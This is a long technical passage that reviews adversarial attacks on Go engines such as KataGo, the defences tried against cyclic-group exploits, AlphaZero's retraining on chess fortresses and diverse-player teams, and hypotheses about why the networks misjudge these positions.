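In a smaller, more direct test, Tseng and colleagues set up a position with a ring on an 11 by 11 board in which Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When the team swapped a single stone to break the ring, that estimate correctly fell to 1.7%. The two positions were nearly identical, so the ring itself seems to have caused the mistake. With 2,048 visits, the transformer evaluated the ring position correctly too, giving White a 6.5% chance.

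This result rules out the idea that engines misjudge rings only because they use convolutions. Network design may still matter. At a given playing strength, the transformer seemed slightly less vulnerable than a small convolutional network that the team trained the same way. A much deeper transformer might also do better, although Tseng and colleagues doubt that a few more layers would help. If depth were the problem, the engine should cope better on small boards, but it still lost often on 13 by 13.

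The transformer also took much less compute to train than KataGo, and the attack used a lot of compute relative to that. Training the transformer took 563 GPU-days, and the extra training for the adversary took 409, nearly three quarters as much.

### Mixing the two designs

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers in a network called ResTNet. The version for full-size Go starts with one convolutional block, followed by three groups of two convolutional blocks and one transformer block. They compared it with a network of ten convolutional blocks and trained both on a million games between strong human players on the Tygem server, not on self-play games.

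Ju and colleagues compared the two networks on 24 games between the cyclic adversary and KataGo. They first tested how well each network predicted who would own the stones in each ring at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet. ResTNet's predictions were confidently wrong much less often, but its error was still slightly higher than the 1 that a network would get by predicting 0, or undecided, for every stone.

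Both networks then played the adversary 30 times from each of the 24 positions. The adversary succeeded in 70% of its games against the convolutional network and in 24% against ResTNet. Since the two networks learned from the same games, the difference is good evidence that the mixed design helps.

However, the test is easier than those Tseng and colleagues used, because the adversary had trained only against KataGo. The vision transformer also lost only 2.5% of its games to that adversary until the team trained the adversary further. Ju and colleagues did not train an adversary against ResTNet, so its rate of 24% may be far below what a determined attacker could achieve. They also don't report whether the advantage would persist after self-play training, in which rings are rare.

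### Why one rule is enough for people

All three defences failed to make the engines as robust as humans. The rings in these attacks vary in size, position and contents, but Go players see them all as versions of the same problem, and the defender can nearly always capture the stones inside in time. Tseng and colleagues, whose team includes a strong player, judge that an amateur would make the right decision virtually every time. They did not test this with amateurs, but it fits the two games in which a novice beat the original adversary.

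Neither the May 2024 network nor the nine-round engine had learned a rule that covers rings in general. The first handled the fixed inner shape almost perfectly but lost most of its games at 4,096 visits when the ring was larger. The second had trained against ways of building rings that any player would recognise as related, but then lost to a small diamond.

The engines did more than memorise positions, because learning about some rings helped them with others. The first four versions of the nine-round engine became steadily better against the adversary with the fixed inner shape, although none of them had played it, and that adversary won only 5% of games against the final version. Adversaries do worse against engines they did not train on, but that alone can't explain the steady improvement. The adversaries' learning also transferred to other engines, though less well. The ninth adversary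 had trained against a different engine, but still won 36% of its games against the December 2023 KataGo network at 4,096 visits.

People also need far fewer examples. KataGo played about 25 million games between December 2022 and May 2024, by a rough count from the project's published training statistics. If 0.08% to 0.3% of them started from special ring positions, it had learned from about 20,000 to 75,000 such games. Pelrine learned the attack from only a few game records, and a beginner can learn the defence from one explanation.

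### Could more training close the gap?

The defences made the engines harder to beat. The table gives each new adversary's results and how much training it received beyond that of the adversary it started from. A dash means Tseng and colleagues do not list that setting in their summary of results.

| Defended engine | New adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Added GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
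| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained original | – | 47% | – | 1,155 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 1,697 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fixed inner shape | – | 65% | 27% | 1,098 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring | – | 75% | 56% | 293 |
| Nine-round engine | Ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 1,005 |
| Nine-round engine | Bamboo joints | 81% | 4% | – | 1,237 |
| Nine-round engine | Opening passes | 91% | 5% | – | 211 |
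| Vision transformer | Retrained original | – | – | 78% | 409 |

No new adversary did as well against a defended KataGo as the original had against the undefended version, and KataGo needed much less search to weaken the new ones. Another summary of the work, also called *Beyond the Board*, concludes that the new attacks were harder to find and required more compute.

The bamboo-joint adversary is the clearest support for that view. It started from an early snapshot of the original adversary, trained for another 1,237 GPU-days and stalled at a 4% win rate against 4,096 visits. The original needed about 2,060 more GPU-days from that snapshot to reach 97%. Even this comparison is uncertain, because the original also made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly improved. At 256 visits, the bamboo-joint adversary succeeded sooner than the original.

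The compute needed to attack KataGo's own networks did not rise steadily. Including all the training that each adversary inherited, the ring attacks used 10% of the victim's training compute in 2022, 13% in both May and December 2023, and 9% in May 2024. (The 2022 figure is lower than Wang and colleagues' 14% because Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo used more compute.) Someone who starts from a published adversary needs compute only for the added training, which took the least compute against the newest network.

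Training an engine to resist a known attack takes far less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, the team used 282 GPU-days to train the engine and 5,114, about 18 times as many, to train adversaries to find rings that the engine still misjudged. Tseng and colleagues think an engine might become safe if researchers could generate a large and varied collection of attacks more quickly. KataGo had already learned to play the flying dagger correctly from positions that its developers added by hand.

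But the flying dagger is one opening sequence in a corner, while rings can occur almost anywhere. They also vary in size, whether they have an eye, how many liberties each group has, whether the group inside is alive and whether there is a ko. With only three possibilities for each of these five features, there would be 243 kinds of ring. Nine rounds cover few of them, so their failure doesn't show that 200 rounds would fail. Whether 200 are needed depends on how much the engine learns about other rings from each one, and the evidence on this is mixed. The adversary with the fixed inner shape lost its effect on KataGo faster than the original had, which suggests that the network may have been learning more easily by then.

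Tseng and colleagues also suggest changing the engine's training so that it learns more from each attack or meets a wider range of opponents. The engine could also keep learning while an attacker looks for weaknesses, instead of staying fixed as it did in these experiments.

### KataGo since the last published attack

The newest KataGo network with a published attack appears to be from May 2024. It was the strongest network of its size, but the project had already begun releasing a larger type that month. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger type because their modified version of KataGo needed more programming to run it.

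According to KataGo's training site, in March 2026 the project uploaded a version of the larger network that a contributor had trained with a new method. In April it added a still larger network, which became its strongest reliably rated one, and began using it to generate training games. The site's updates from 2022 to April 2026 don't mention cyclic groups, but they also omit the start of the ring training in December 2022, so they are weak evidence about whether that training has continued or worked.

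Around August 2026, KataGo also released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reports in *Transformers are here* that they give significantly stronger analysis and misread complicated fights less often, but it gives no results for cyclic groups. ResTNet's results suggest that the new design might help, though the vision transformer's losses are a reason not to assume that it solves the problem. Testing this would require training a new adversary against these networks, because even if the old adversaries lost every game, other cyclic groups would remain untested.

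## Retraining AlphaZero on puzzles, and teams of diverse players

In 2023, Zahavy and colleagues at DeepMind published a chess counterpart to KataGo's training on cyclic groups. They had AlphaZero practise on fortresses and other positions that engines misjudge, and it learned to evaluate nearly all of them correctly. However, it generalized poorly to a kind of locked position it had not practised. They then trained a team of AlphaZero players to play differently from one another, a method that needs no practice on such positions. The team solved many more ordinary hard puzzles than a single AlphaZero, but only a few more fortresses.

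### The Penrose set and the Challenge set

The Penrose set contains the 53 positions on which the researchers also tested Stockfish and Crystal. Seventeen are Penrose's position and its variations, and twelve are a second position by Penrose and its variations. The other 24 are fortresses and blocked positions, some from earlier collections and others composed by the team. An engine solves a position if its score after searching is within 0.25 of the true result, where a loss counts as 0, a draw as 0.5 and a win as 1. For a draw, any score between 0.25 and 0.75 is enough, and the engine does not have to choose a move.

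The second Penrose position shows how much a small variation can matter. White is to move and can draw:

```
8  k n b . . . . .
7  . b . p . . . .
6  p . p P b . . .
5  P . P . . . . .
4  . . . . . . p .
3  . . . . . . P p
2  . . . . . . . P
1  K . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Black is 12 points ahead, but the pieces in the corner cannot get out. The bishop on e6 can move, but only on light squares, and all of White's pawns are on dark ones. If that bishop is removed, White wins by walking the king across the board, capturing the pawns on g4 and h3, and promoting a pawn. If the bishop on c8 is removed instead, Black wins because the black king can escape from the corner.

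The Challenge set tests an engine's moves with 15 puzzles, each of which requires the only correct move at every step, sometimes against several different replies. Nine of the puzzles are draws, and in most of those the defender still has to build the fortress, as in Rudolph's wall of pawns. The set also includes wins that engines tend to miss, such as Alexei Shirov's bishop sacrifice against Veselin Topalov in 1998.

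Some of the published percentages do not fit these set sizes. AlphaZero's scores on the Challenge set before and after practice correspond to 2 and 13 puzzles out of 17, not 15. Its first score on the Penrose set corresponds to 2 positions out of 55, but its later scores fit 53. The sets may have changed slightly between experiments. The differences are too small to affect the conclusions, but on sets of this size one puzzle can change a score by several percentage points.

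### Practice without solutions

For the practice experiments, Zahavy and colleagues used a training set-up that took less than a day instead of a week but produced a weaker engine. One version of AlphaZero trained in the ordinary way. Another started half of its games from the normal opening position and half from a position chosen at random from the two sets. It was given no solutions and learned from the results of its games, as in ordinary self-play. In Penrose's position, for example, careful play by White leads to a draw, which moves the network's estimate towards zero.

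The team made three more changes, each added to the ones before. The table shows the share of each set that AlphaZero solved with a million simulations per position.

| Training | Challenge set | Penrose set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Half of games start from puzzles | 76.47% | 96.23% |
| Games also start from later steps of a puzzle | 88.23% | 96.23% |
| More varied choice of moves | 94.11% | 96.23% |
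| Some games start closer to the fifty-move limit | 94.11% | 100% |

The first two changes help with exploration. In a puzzle like Rudolph's, White has to sacrifice a piece and then play several precise moves to complete the wall. If AlphaZero never plays the whole sequence, it can't learn from its games that the sacrifice works. The first change, starting some games halfway through the sequence, lets the network learn that the later positions are draws, so a search from the beginning can recognise them. The second change made AlphaZero choose the first 15 moves of each game at random, so it sometimes tried a move its search had not ranked first.

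The last change concerns the fifty-move rule. AlphaZero's network receives the current count of half-moves towards the limit of 100. The team added copies of the puzzle positions with the count already at 20, 40, 60 or 80. From a count of 80, the defender only has to hold out for ten more moves by each side, so the network more easily learns which positions end in draws.

Practice changed the network's evaluation as well as the final score. In Penrose's position, the ordinary network rated all of White's legal moves about equally promising and predicted a win for White, who is 29 points behind in material. The search then changed the estimate to a loss. After practice, both the network and the search evaluated the king moves as draws and the other moves as losses. The ordinary network also predicted a White win in the second Penrose position, but the search corrected the estimate to a draw.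 In both positions, the network's first estimate erred in White's favor, although Black has more material.

The jump from 3.64% to 96.23% would have been smaller with a stronger engine, since fully trained AlphaZero solved 40.9% of the Penrose set with the same million simulations and no practice. The fast set-up with practice still did far better than that, but nobody reported how much practice would improve a fully trained engine.

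AlphaZero also practised a great deal on each position. The two sets contain 68 positions, so each position started about 0.7% of all training games, or more than 7,000 games in a run of a million. By comparison, KataGo's developers at first started only 0.08% of games from their whole collection of rings. The experiment tested AlphaZero only on puzzles, so it does not show whether so much practice weakens its play in ordinary games.

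Zahavy and colleagues think the results count against Penrose's suggestion that such positions reveal something no computer can do, because AlphaZero learned to solve them by trial and error, which is an ordinary computation. They attribute the difficulty to the training games, which contain nothing similar. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in its first nine hours of training (Quanta Magazine, 2023), but two players who are both trying to win will hardly ever reach a position with three dark-squared bishops and a queen trapped behind its own pawns.

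### How much carried over to other positions

To test AlphaZero on positions it had not practised, the team also divided the Penrose set, at first randomly, into 36 positions for practice and 17 for testing. AlphaZero solved 15 of the 17 test positions (88.24%). Most of these closely resembled positions it had practised, because the random division put variations on the same theme in both groups.

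In the other, out-of-distribution test, AlphaZero practised on every position except Penrose's original and its variations, then had to evaluate those 17. It solved 2 of them (11.76%). Zahavy and colleagues describe this as training on one Penrose position and testing on the other, but the practice positions also included the 24 other fortresses and blockades. Practising on 36 positions, nearly all of them locked, therefore taught AlphaZero little or nothing about the 17 it was tested on.

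A program that called every position a draw would score 86.8% on the Penrose set, since 46 of the 53 positions are draws according to the answers in the appendix. AlphaZero scored about the same in the first test, 88.24%. It may have learned which features make a position a draw, or only that positions like these usually are draws, and the score is consistent with either. In the out-of-distribution test, calling every position a draw would have solved 15 of the 17 positions. AlphaZero solved two, so even a general tendency to treat locked positions as draws did not carry over.

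AlphaZero did learn something more specific when it practised on the full set. It solved 51 of the 53 positions, so it must have evaluated at least five of the seven wins and losses correctly. One of these might be the second Penrose position without a bishop. But AlphaZero had played thousands of games from these exact positions and could have learned each one separately.

These results resemble those in Go, where KataGo learned to handle the rings it practised but lost to larger ones. The chess test was smaller, used a weaker engine, and included positions that differ more from one another than rings do.

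### Could a program supply the missing positions?

If an engine learns only about positions similar to those it practises, one remedy is to give it far more positions to practise on. Some of the same researchers have since trained a neural network to compose chess puzzles, though for people and not as practice for engines (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025, *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*). They first trained it on puzzles that the website Lichess takes from real games, then rewarded it for composing puzzles with one clearly best move that a strong engine search finds and a weak one misses. The share of its positions that qualified as counter-intuitive puzzles rose from 0.22% to 2.5%.

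When trained to maximise this reward, the network soon began generating the same successful puzzle repeatedly. The team fixed this by rewarding a position only if it differed enough from earlier ones.

The method would need major changes before it could supply fortresses like Penrose's, because the reward excludes them in three ways. It requires one clearly best move, and Penrose's position has four that draw equally well. Feng and colleagues also measure how counter-intuitive a puzzle is mainly by the depth at which Stockfish first finds the solution, which is undefined if Stockfish never finds it. A position also earns nothing if it has more pieces of one kind than a player starts with, which rules out Black's three bishops. The piece limit is easy to drop, but the depth measure is harder to replace, because a program that composes positions engines misjudge needs some way other than an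 engine to check the answers.

### One network, ten players

The players in the diverse team learn from different kinds of games, without practising on the puzzles, in the hope that a position unfamiliar to one will be more familiar to another. Steingrimsson, the grandmaster who tested Leela on altered fortresses, had already suggested that diverse players might solve more of these fortresses.

The ten players in the fully trained team share one network. Along with the board, the network receives a label that specifies which player it should play as. The label consists of ten extra layers of input, each the size of the board, with ones everywhere in the chosen player's layer and zeros in the others. With different labels, the same weights can produce different moves and evaluations for the same position. The whole team plays as many training games as a single AlphaZero.

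Player 0 trains only to win. The other nine also earn a reward for reaching different positions from their teammates. If *r*<sub>e</sub> is the ordinary reward for the result of the game, player *i* receives

$$r^i = \lambda_i\, r_e + (1-\lambda_i)\, r_d^i$$

where λ is 1 for player 0 and the same smaller number for everyone else. The diversity reward *r*<sub>d</sub> depends on where each player's pieces usually stand. Let φ(*s*) record which piece occupies each square in position *s*, along with the castling rights, and let ψ<sup>*i*</sup> be the average of φ over player *i*'s games. If *j* is the teammate with the most similar average, then

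$$r_d^i(s) = \left[1 - \left(\frac{\lVert \psi^i - \psi^j \rVert}{\ell_0}\right)^{3}\right] \phi(s)\cdot(\psi^i - \psi^j)$$

The number ℓ<sub>0</sub> sets how far apart the players should be. The bracket is positive when they are closer than that, so the reward pushes them apart, and negative when they are farther apart, so the reward pulls them back together.

Suppose φ records only whether White has pawns on e4 and g3, and ℓ<sub>0</sub> is 0.5. Player *i* has the e4 pawn in 45% of positions and the g3 pawn in 55%. The nearest teammate's figures are 60% and 35%. The differences are −0.15 and 0.20, so the distance between the players is 0.25 and the bracket is 1 − (0.25/0.5)<sup>3</sup> = 0.875. A position with only the g3 pawn gives player *i* a reward of 0.875 × 0.20 = 0.175, and one with only the e4 pawn gives a reward of about −0.13. Player *i* therefore learns to play g3 more often.

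At a distance of 0.5, the bracket is zero, so the player can concentrate on winning. If the differences grow to −0.60 and 0.80, the distance is 1 and the bracket is 1 − 2<sup>3</sup> = −7. The g3 pawn now lowers the player's reward by 5.6, while the e4 pawn raises it by 4.2. Without this change of sign, a player could keep increasing its diversity reward by playing strange and terrible chess.

The players developed different habits. Player 5 often pushes the g-pawn to make room for a bishop on g2, while player 3 castles later than the others and occasionally queenside. Zahavy and colleagues counted how many different moves the ten players chose in each of 3,233 opening positions. The average was 1.26 moves with a single search simulation, 2.45 with 400, and 1.65 with 100,000. The players' choices therefore varied less with 100,000 simulations than with 400, the number they used in training.

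These are differences between styles of normal chess. For instance, the white queen stays on the board for 48% of the game when player 0 has White and 52% when player 4 has Black. The reward measures where pieces stand, not whether pawns are locked or a large material advantage is useless. It doesn't steer players towards fortresses in particular, so there was no strong reason to expect any of the ten to become familiar with them.

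### Choosing one player's answer

Each player searches a puzzle separately, and the ten searches may end in different answers. Zahavy and colleagues report two kinds of team score. The oracle score counts a puzzle as solved if any player solved it. Nobody could use this method on a new position, because it requires knowing the solution. The usable score counts only the answer of one player, which the program selects from the search results by a fixed rule. The team compared four rules:

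- Visits selects the player whose favourite move has the most visits.
- Value selects the player with the highest estimate of its own chances.
- Lower confidence bound also looks for a high value but subtracts more from moves that the search has tested less.
- Gap first finds all the players whose estimates are close to the highest one, then selects the lowest of these.

If three players estimate the value of a position at 0.62, 0.60 and 0.20, and the allowed gap is 0.05, the Gap rule selects the second player. The rule makes it less likely that a single overconfident estimate determines the choice. The puzzle results below use this rule.

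The last three rules favour optimistic players, which helps when defending a fortress and hurts when attacking one. Suppose White is defending and nine players estimate White's position at −0.9, while the tenth correctly recognises a draw and estimates 0. Such a rule selects the tenth player because its estimate is the highest. If White is attacking, nine players may estimate 0.9 and the tenth 0, so the rule selects one of the nine that are wrong.

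The Penrose set contains both kinds of position. In one of the second kind, White is to move with nine light-squared bishops but cannot win, because Black defends on the dark squares. (White also has three pawns left, so no legal game could produce this many bishops on one colour.) A player that correctly evaluated this position as a draw would have little chance of being selected unless its teammates did too.

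### Results on the puzzles

Besides the Penrose and Challenge sets, the researchers used three larger collections. The Strategic Test Suite has 1,088 positions that test long-term judgment, and it gives partial credit for good moves. The Lichess set has 560 difficult puzzles that Stockfish 15 failed to solve in a short search. Hard Talkchess has 200 positions that computer-chess enthusiasts gathered over the years because they were difficult for engines.

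The table gives the solve rates of the fully trained engines. Simulation counts are per player, so the team of ten uses ten times as many in total.

| Set | Simulations | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Team, usable | Team, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose | 1 million | 40.9% | 40.9% | 41.5% | 43.4% |
| Penrose | 100 million | 45.3% | 50.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% |
| Challenge | 1 million | 28.9% | 15.6% | 17.8% | 40.0% |
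| Challenge | 100 million | 30.0% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 53.3% |
| Hard Talkchess | 1 million | 32.4% | 49.6% | 60.2% | 69.0% |
| Hard Talkchess | 100 million | 66.0% | 68.4% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| Lichess | 1 million | 85.5% | 87.3% | 94.3% | 96.1% |
| Lichess | 100 million | 93.7% | 96.1% | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Strategic Test Suite | 1 million | 96.0% | 95.3% | 96.1% | 99.1% |
| Strategic Test Suite | 100 million | 97.0% | 96.8% | 97.2% | 99.4% |

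The team helped most on Hard Talkchess. With 100 million simulations, it solved 77.6% of the positions, against 66.0% for AlphaZero. Player 0 alone solved 68.4%, so most of the gain came from choosing well among the players.

On the Penrose set, choosing among the players made almost no difference. The usable score was one position lower than player 0's in one of three test runs with 100 million simulations, and one position higher in one run with a million. With 100 million simulations, the team solved about two more of the 53 positions than AlphaZero, and the oracle solved only five more.

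The Challenge results are too unstable to support a firm conclusion, because each of the 15 puzzles is worth almost 7 percentage points. The team did worse than AlphaZero at a million simulations but better at 100 million. With the fast training set-up, which used five players, player 0 again matched or beat AlphaZero on most of the five puzzle sets.

The claim in the paper's abstract that the diverse team solved even the challenging Penrose positions is true of some players and some positions, but Stockfish 15 did better on the set as a whole. With twenty minutes per position, it solved 57%, more than the team's oracle score. A team of diverse players was therefore not the best available way to evaluate these fortresses, even in 2023. The comparison does not show which method is more efficient, because the two engines used different hardware and amounts of computation.

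### The gain of 50 Elo points

The team also beat AlphaZero in games that started from a range of openings. Player 0 scored 54.25%, and the other nine scored between 53.08% and 54.22%. When Zahavy and colleagues selected a player for each opening with the Gap rule, the score rose to 57.18%. Turning the Elo formula around gives the difference in rating for an expected score *E*:

$$\Delta = 400 \log_{10}\frac{E}{1-E} = 400 \log_{10}\frac{0.5718}{0.4282} \approx 50$$

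By the same formula, player 0 is about 30 points stronger than AlphaZero, so selecting a player for each opening adds about 20 points. Each player's score has a standard error of 0.34 percentage points, so the gain from selection is much larger than chance would explain, but most differences between individual players are not.

The selection method limits how useful the gain is. In the puzzle tests, the program chose a player based on the search results for that position. In the match, it chose the player that had scored best from the same opening against the same opponent in 499 other runs. A tournament engine could do the same if it could first play hundreds of practice games against its opponent. Against an unknown opponent, it would have to assume that the players' strengths in each opening were the same as against earlier opponents.

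The match shows that the players are good at different things. Player 0 had the best overall score but was not the best player in any single opening. The result provides little evidence about fortresses, though, because the games began from normal openings and tested general strength.

### Diversity, search or retries

A team of ten gets ten attempts at each puzzle and ten times as much search. Either could raise its score even if the players' different styles had no effect. To test this, Zahavy and colleagues used the Lichess set and the fast training set-up to compare the diverse team with repeated attempts by player 0, using a different random seed for each search. The diverse team did better at every team size and every amount of search, on both the oracle score and the usable score.

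This shows that repetition alone doesn't fully explain the result, but the comparison is an easy one for the diverse team to win. AlphaZero's search in these tests used chance only to break ties, so a second attempt by the same player would often follow much the same path as the first. Separately trained copies of AlphaZero are a harder comparison, because each starts from different random weights and learns from different games. When the researchers combined three such copies, they too solved more puzzles together than one did alone. A team can therefore solve more puzzles even when its players aren't rewarded for being different, although training three networks takes three times as much computation.

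The table of solve rates allows another rough comparison. Ten players with a million simulations each use 10 million in total, a tenth of what AlphaZero uses at its larger setting. On the Lichess set, the team still scored slightly higher, at 94.3% against 93.7%, so for these puzzles different players were clearly a better use of computation than a longer search by one. The longer search, with its tenfold computation, did better on Hard Talkchess (66.0% to 60.2%), the Penrose set (45.3% to 41.5%) and the Challenge set (30.0% to 17.8%).

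The team's relative gain on the Lichess set was largest with 625 simulations per player and shrank with more. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that medium-strength players may have more room to differ, because the best players tend to choose the same good moves. Alternatively, the players may have learned to differ specifically at 400 simulations, the number used in training to calculate the diversity reward. Either explanation would make the method less useful for an engine that searches for a long time.

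The team gained less from having several members when the players searched the puzzles using only their chances of winning, without the reward for being different. The reward therefore seems to lead players to examine moves that their teammates neglect. This would help most in puzzles that depend on one surprising move, which is often what makes a Lichess puzzle hard. It would help less in a finished fortress, where the engine usually has plenty of safe moves and only the evaluation is wrong.

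A single player achieved some of the gain on its own. Player 0 never receives the diversity reward, yet it beat AlphaZero in the match and on most of the puzzle sets. It shares a network with nine players that bring in other kinds of positions, and it may have learned from those positions. But the researchers had the resources to train only one full-size network of each kind, so an unusually good or bad training run could also explain part of the difference.

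### A team against a trained adversary

The diverse team faced a fixed collection of puzzles and a match opponent playing ordinary chess, but no adversary trained to beat it. This matters because, in the experiments on Go engines, several defended engines easily beat the old adversaries and then lost to new ones. Tseng and colleagues suggested training Go engines against a wider range of opponents, and a team of diverse players would be one way to provide that range.

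A team would protect an engine only if its members made different mistakes, and on the Penrose set the ten players mostly made the same mistakes. With 100 million simulations, all ten failed on 24 of the 53 positions. If each player solved half of the set and their errors were independent, all ten would fail together on about one position in a thousand. In Go, KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a transformer all misjudged cyclic groups, even though different groups of people had built them. Those engines differ from one another more than the players that the diversity reward creates within one network. An adversary could look for errors that all the players share.

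Variety could still make an attack harder. The cyclic adversary, which had learned to predict KataGo's replies, rarely beat Leela Zero. If an engine changed players at random during a game, an adversary would need a trap that worked against most of them. A fixed selection rule would give less protection, because an attacker with a copy of the network could run all ten searches and apply the same rule.

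The choice of training opponents may also matter more in Go than it did in these chess experiments. Zahavy and colleagues tried six schemes for matching team members against one another, including one in which each player faced only itself, and none was clearly better than the others. They suggest this is because chess is largely transitive, so a player that learns to beat strong opponents will usually beat weak ones too. The cyclic adversary broke that pattern in Go, so a Go engine might learn something from weak, unusual opponents that it could not learn from strong ones.

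## Why the networks misjudge these positions

Go engines may misjudge cyclic groups because of their networks' design, because they learn by self-play, or because large rings are rare in their training games. David Wu, KataGo's author, has proposed the most specific explanation, that the networks count a ring's liberties more than once. No explanation of why chess engines misjudge fortresses is as detailed, and recent studies of the inner workings of chess networks have looked at other concepts.

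### Counting the same liberties twice

Wu compares a convolutional network like KataGo's to a game of telephone, because information about a distant liberty has to travel from neighbour to neighbour, one layer at a time. He suggests the network learns to pass running totals along a group. If a stone receives a count of three liberties from the east and has one of its own, it passes four to the west. A separate total travels in the opposite direction.

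The following calculation is only an illustration, since nobody has worked out what KataGo actually computes. Assign each liberty to one stone, and let *c*<sub>i</sub> be the number of liberties assigned to stone *i*. In round *t*, stone *i* sends its neighbour *j* the message

$$m_{i\to j}^{(t)} = c_i + \sum_{k\neq j} m_{k\to i}^{(t-1)}$$

The sum covers the messages *i* received in the previous round from its other neighbours in the group, and every message starts at zero. A stone's estimate of the group's liberties is its own count plus the latest messages from all its neighbours.

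Suppose a chain of 12 stones has 3 liberties. The stones at the ends have only one neighbour each, so they only ever send their own count. After 11 rounds every stone has the correct total of 3, and further rounds change nothing. The method also works on a group that branches, as long as no branch rejoins the rest.

Joining the ends forms a ring, such as the outline of a four-by-four square. After 11 rounds, a stone with no liberties of its own has received the liberties of all the other stones, 3 in all, from messages travelling clockwise, and the same 3 again from messages travelling the other way, so its total is 6. Nothing stops the messages, so the total keeps growing.

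| Rounds | Total on the chain | Total on the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3 | 6 |
| 23 | 3 | 12 |
| 35 | 3 | 18 |

A real network has a fixed number of layers, so the count can't grow forever, but even doubling it could change a decision. In a capturing race, a ring with 3 liberties would normally lose to a neighbouring group with 5. A network that counts 6 liberties for the ring will predict that the ring wins. Stopping after five rounds would prevent the double counting on this ring, but would miss liberties on long chains, which are far more common than rings.

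A comment in the same online discussion compares this to a familiar programming mistake. A program that walks through a group has to record which stones it has visited. Without that record, the program is simpler and still works on every branching group, but on a ring it keeps circling. Wu, posting as lightvector, suggested that networks may count eyes in the same way. That would be even more serious, because a ring with one eye would seem to have two and so look permanently safe.

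### Why training would leave the error in place

Large rings whose safety is in doubt are very rare, and when one arises, it often survives because of its false eyes, so the faulty method gives the right answer by luck. A correct method would use more of the network's capacity, be harder to learn, and help in almost none of the training games. Small rings around a single eye, by contrast, are extremely common, a few layers can cover the whole shape, and the network has to recognise them anyway to count eyes.

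Wu was more than 70% confident that convolutions and scarce data are the main reason for the error, even if his explanation is wrong about the details of how the network counts.

Wu gave his reasons in reply to a sceptic, who had pointed out that KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. He had compared positions in which one group surrounds another. KataGo misjudged them when the surrounding group linked back to itself, but not when opposing stones cut the surrounding group at one place, even though the group inside still could not get out. It made no difference whether the liberties were inside or outside the ring.

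These tests are good evidence that the closed loop causes the error, but weaker evidence that the network adds up liberties, because any method that treats a large loop as a sign of strength would fail on the same positions.

KataGo receives some liberty counts as an input, which Wang and colleagues say mitigates older Go engines' tendency to overlook the capture of very large groups. The input marks only stones with one, two or three liberties, so it can't correct the count for a ring that has more. But KataGo often gives itself a high chance of winning until one move before it loses the ring, when the ring must have few liberties left. Its network may therefore also misjudge something that the input leaves out, such as eyes or the liberties that the ring could still gain.

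KataGo also misjudges some rings with one stone missing. Such a group is strictly a chain, so the counting method should judge it correctly. The network may pass counts across a gap that the owner could easily close. This would usually be sensible, since Go players also treat such stones as connected.

### Inside KataGo's network

To find where the error arises, Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, on pairs of nearly identical positions. One position in each pair had a complete ring, and in the other the team had broken the ring by recolouring or moving a stone or two. The change barely affected the score and did not alter the best moves or which groups were safe. The team built one pair by hand and took another from a game that a member had played against KataGo. The ring was doomed in both pairs, and many versions of KataGo evaluated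 the two positions in each pair very differently.

Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. In the position from the real game, the two sets of activations were still fairly similar at layer 25. At layer 26, about two thirds of the way through the network, two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels stood out in the hand-built pair.

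The team also compared nine snapshots of KataGo from different stages of training, the last two of which had been trained on rings. Given the same ring position, the newest snapshot hardly differed from the original victim in the first 11 layers. The difference then grew and became pronounced around layer 21. At layer 26 it was concentrated in the same few channels that changed when the team broke the ring.

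Two more pairs of positions served as checks. In the first, the ring was safe whether or not it was complete, and the channels still differed, but less strongly. In the second, the ring was broken in both positions, and moving a stone produced no unusual difference in those channels.

Wang and colleagues caution that layer 26 may not be the source of the problem, because the networks had already diverged several layers earlier. The channels may also have little to do with rings. Breaking a doomed ring changed KataGo's estimate of who was winning, so a channel that tracks the likely winner would change across the whole board too. It would also change less when the ring was safe, and not at all when the altered stone was irrelevant. A better test would compare two positions with no ring nearby, where an ordinary group is safe in one and doomed in the other.

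The study did not alter the channels. If copying their values from the broken ring into the complete one corrected KataGo's evaluation, that would show that they contribute to the error. Showing that they carry liberty counts would take further evidence. Haoxing Du, who had studied Leela Zero's policy network, thought in 2023 that it would probably not be hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works. A group that had looked at a related problem with liberty counting had made little progress.

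### Network design, self-play or scarce data

Wu's hypothesis depends partly on convolutions, but the vision transformer's defeats show that convolutions can't be the only cause. A transformer can connect distant points within a single layer, but it probably still needs several layers to trace which stones belong to one group, and it could learn a shortcut that fails on rings. Wu had said before the experiment that the result could go either way.

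After the transformer failed, Tseng and colleagues named self-play as a likely remaining cause. An engine that only plays itself always faces an opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way, so it may stop exploring too early. If both copies rate a doomed ring as safe, neither tries to capture it. The ring survives to the end of the game, and that result trains the network to rate such rings as safe.

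Self-play may well contribute to the error, but it isn't necessary for it. Ju and colleagues trained a convolutional network on human games, without self-play, and it still judged cyclic groups very badly. The network was small and an adversary had set up the positions, so general weakness may explain part of its error.

An engine can learn about rings through self-play. KataGo learned to handle many of them once some of its self-play games started from ring positions, which Wu had spent several hours preparing. Many of these positions showed the same group with different numbers of liberties, or with different numbers of eyes that look false but work in a ring. These variations make it harder for the network to rely on a rule that every ring is safe.

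The success of this training suggests that the earlier games contained too few useful examples. Wang and colleagues also compared three types of KataGo network, all convolutional but of different sizes and layouts. As the amount of training data increased, all three became harder for the original adversary to beat, at roughly the same rate. For these networks, data seems to have mattered more than size or layout.

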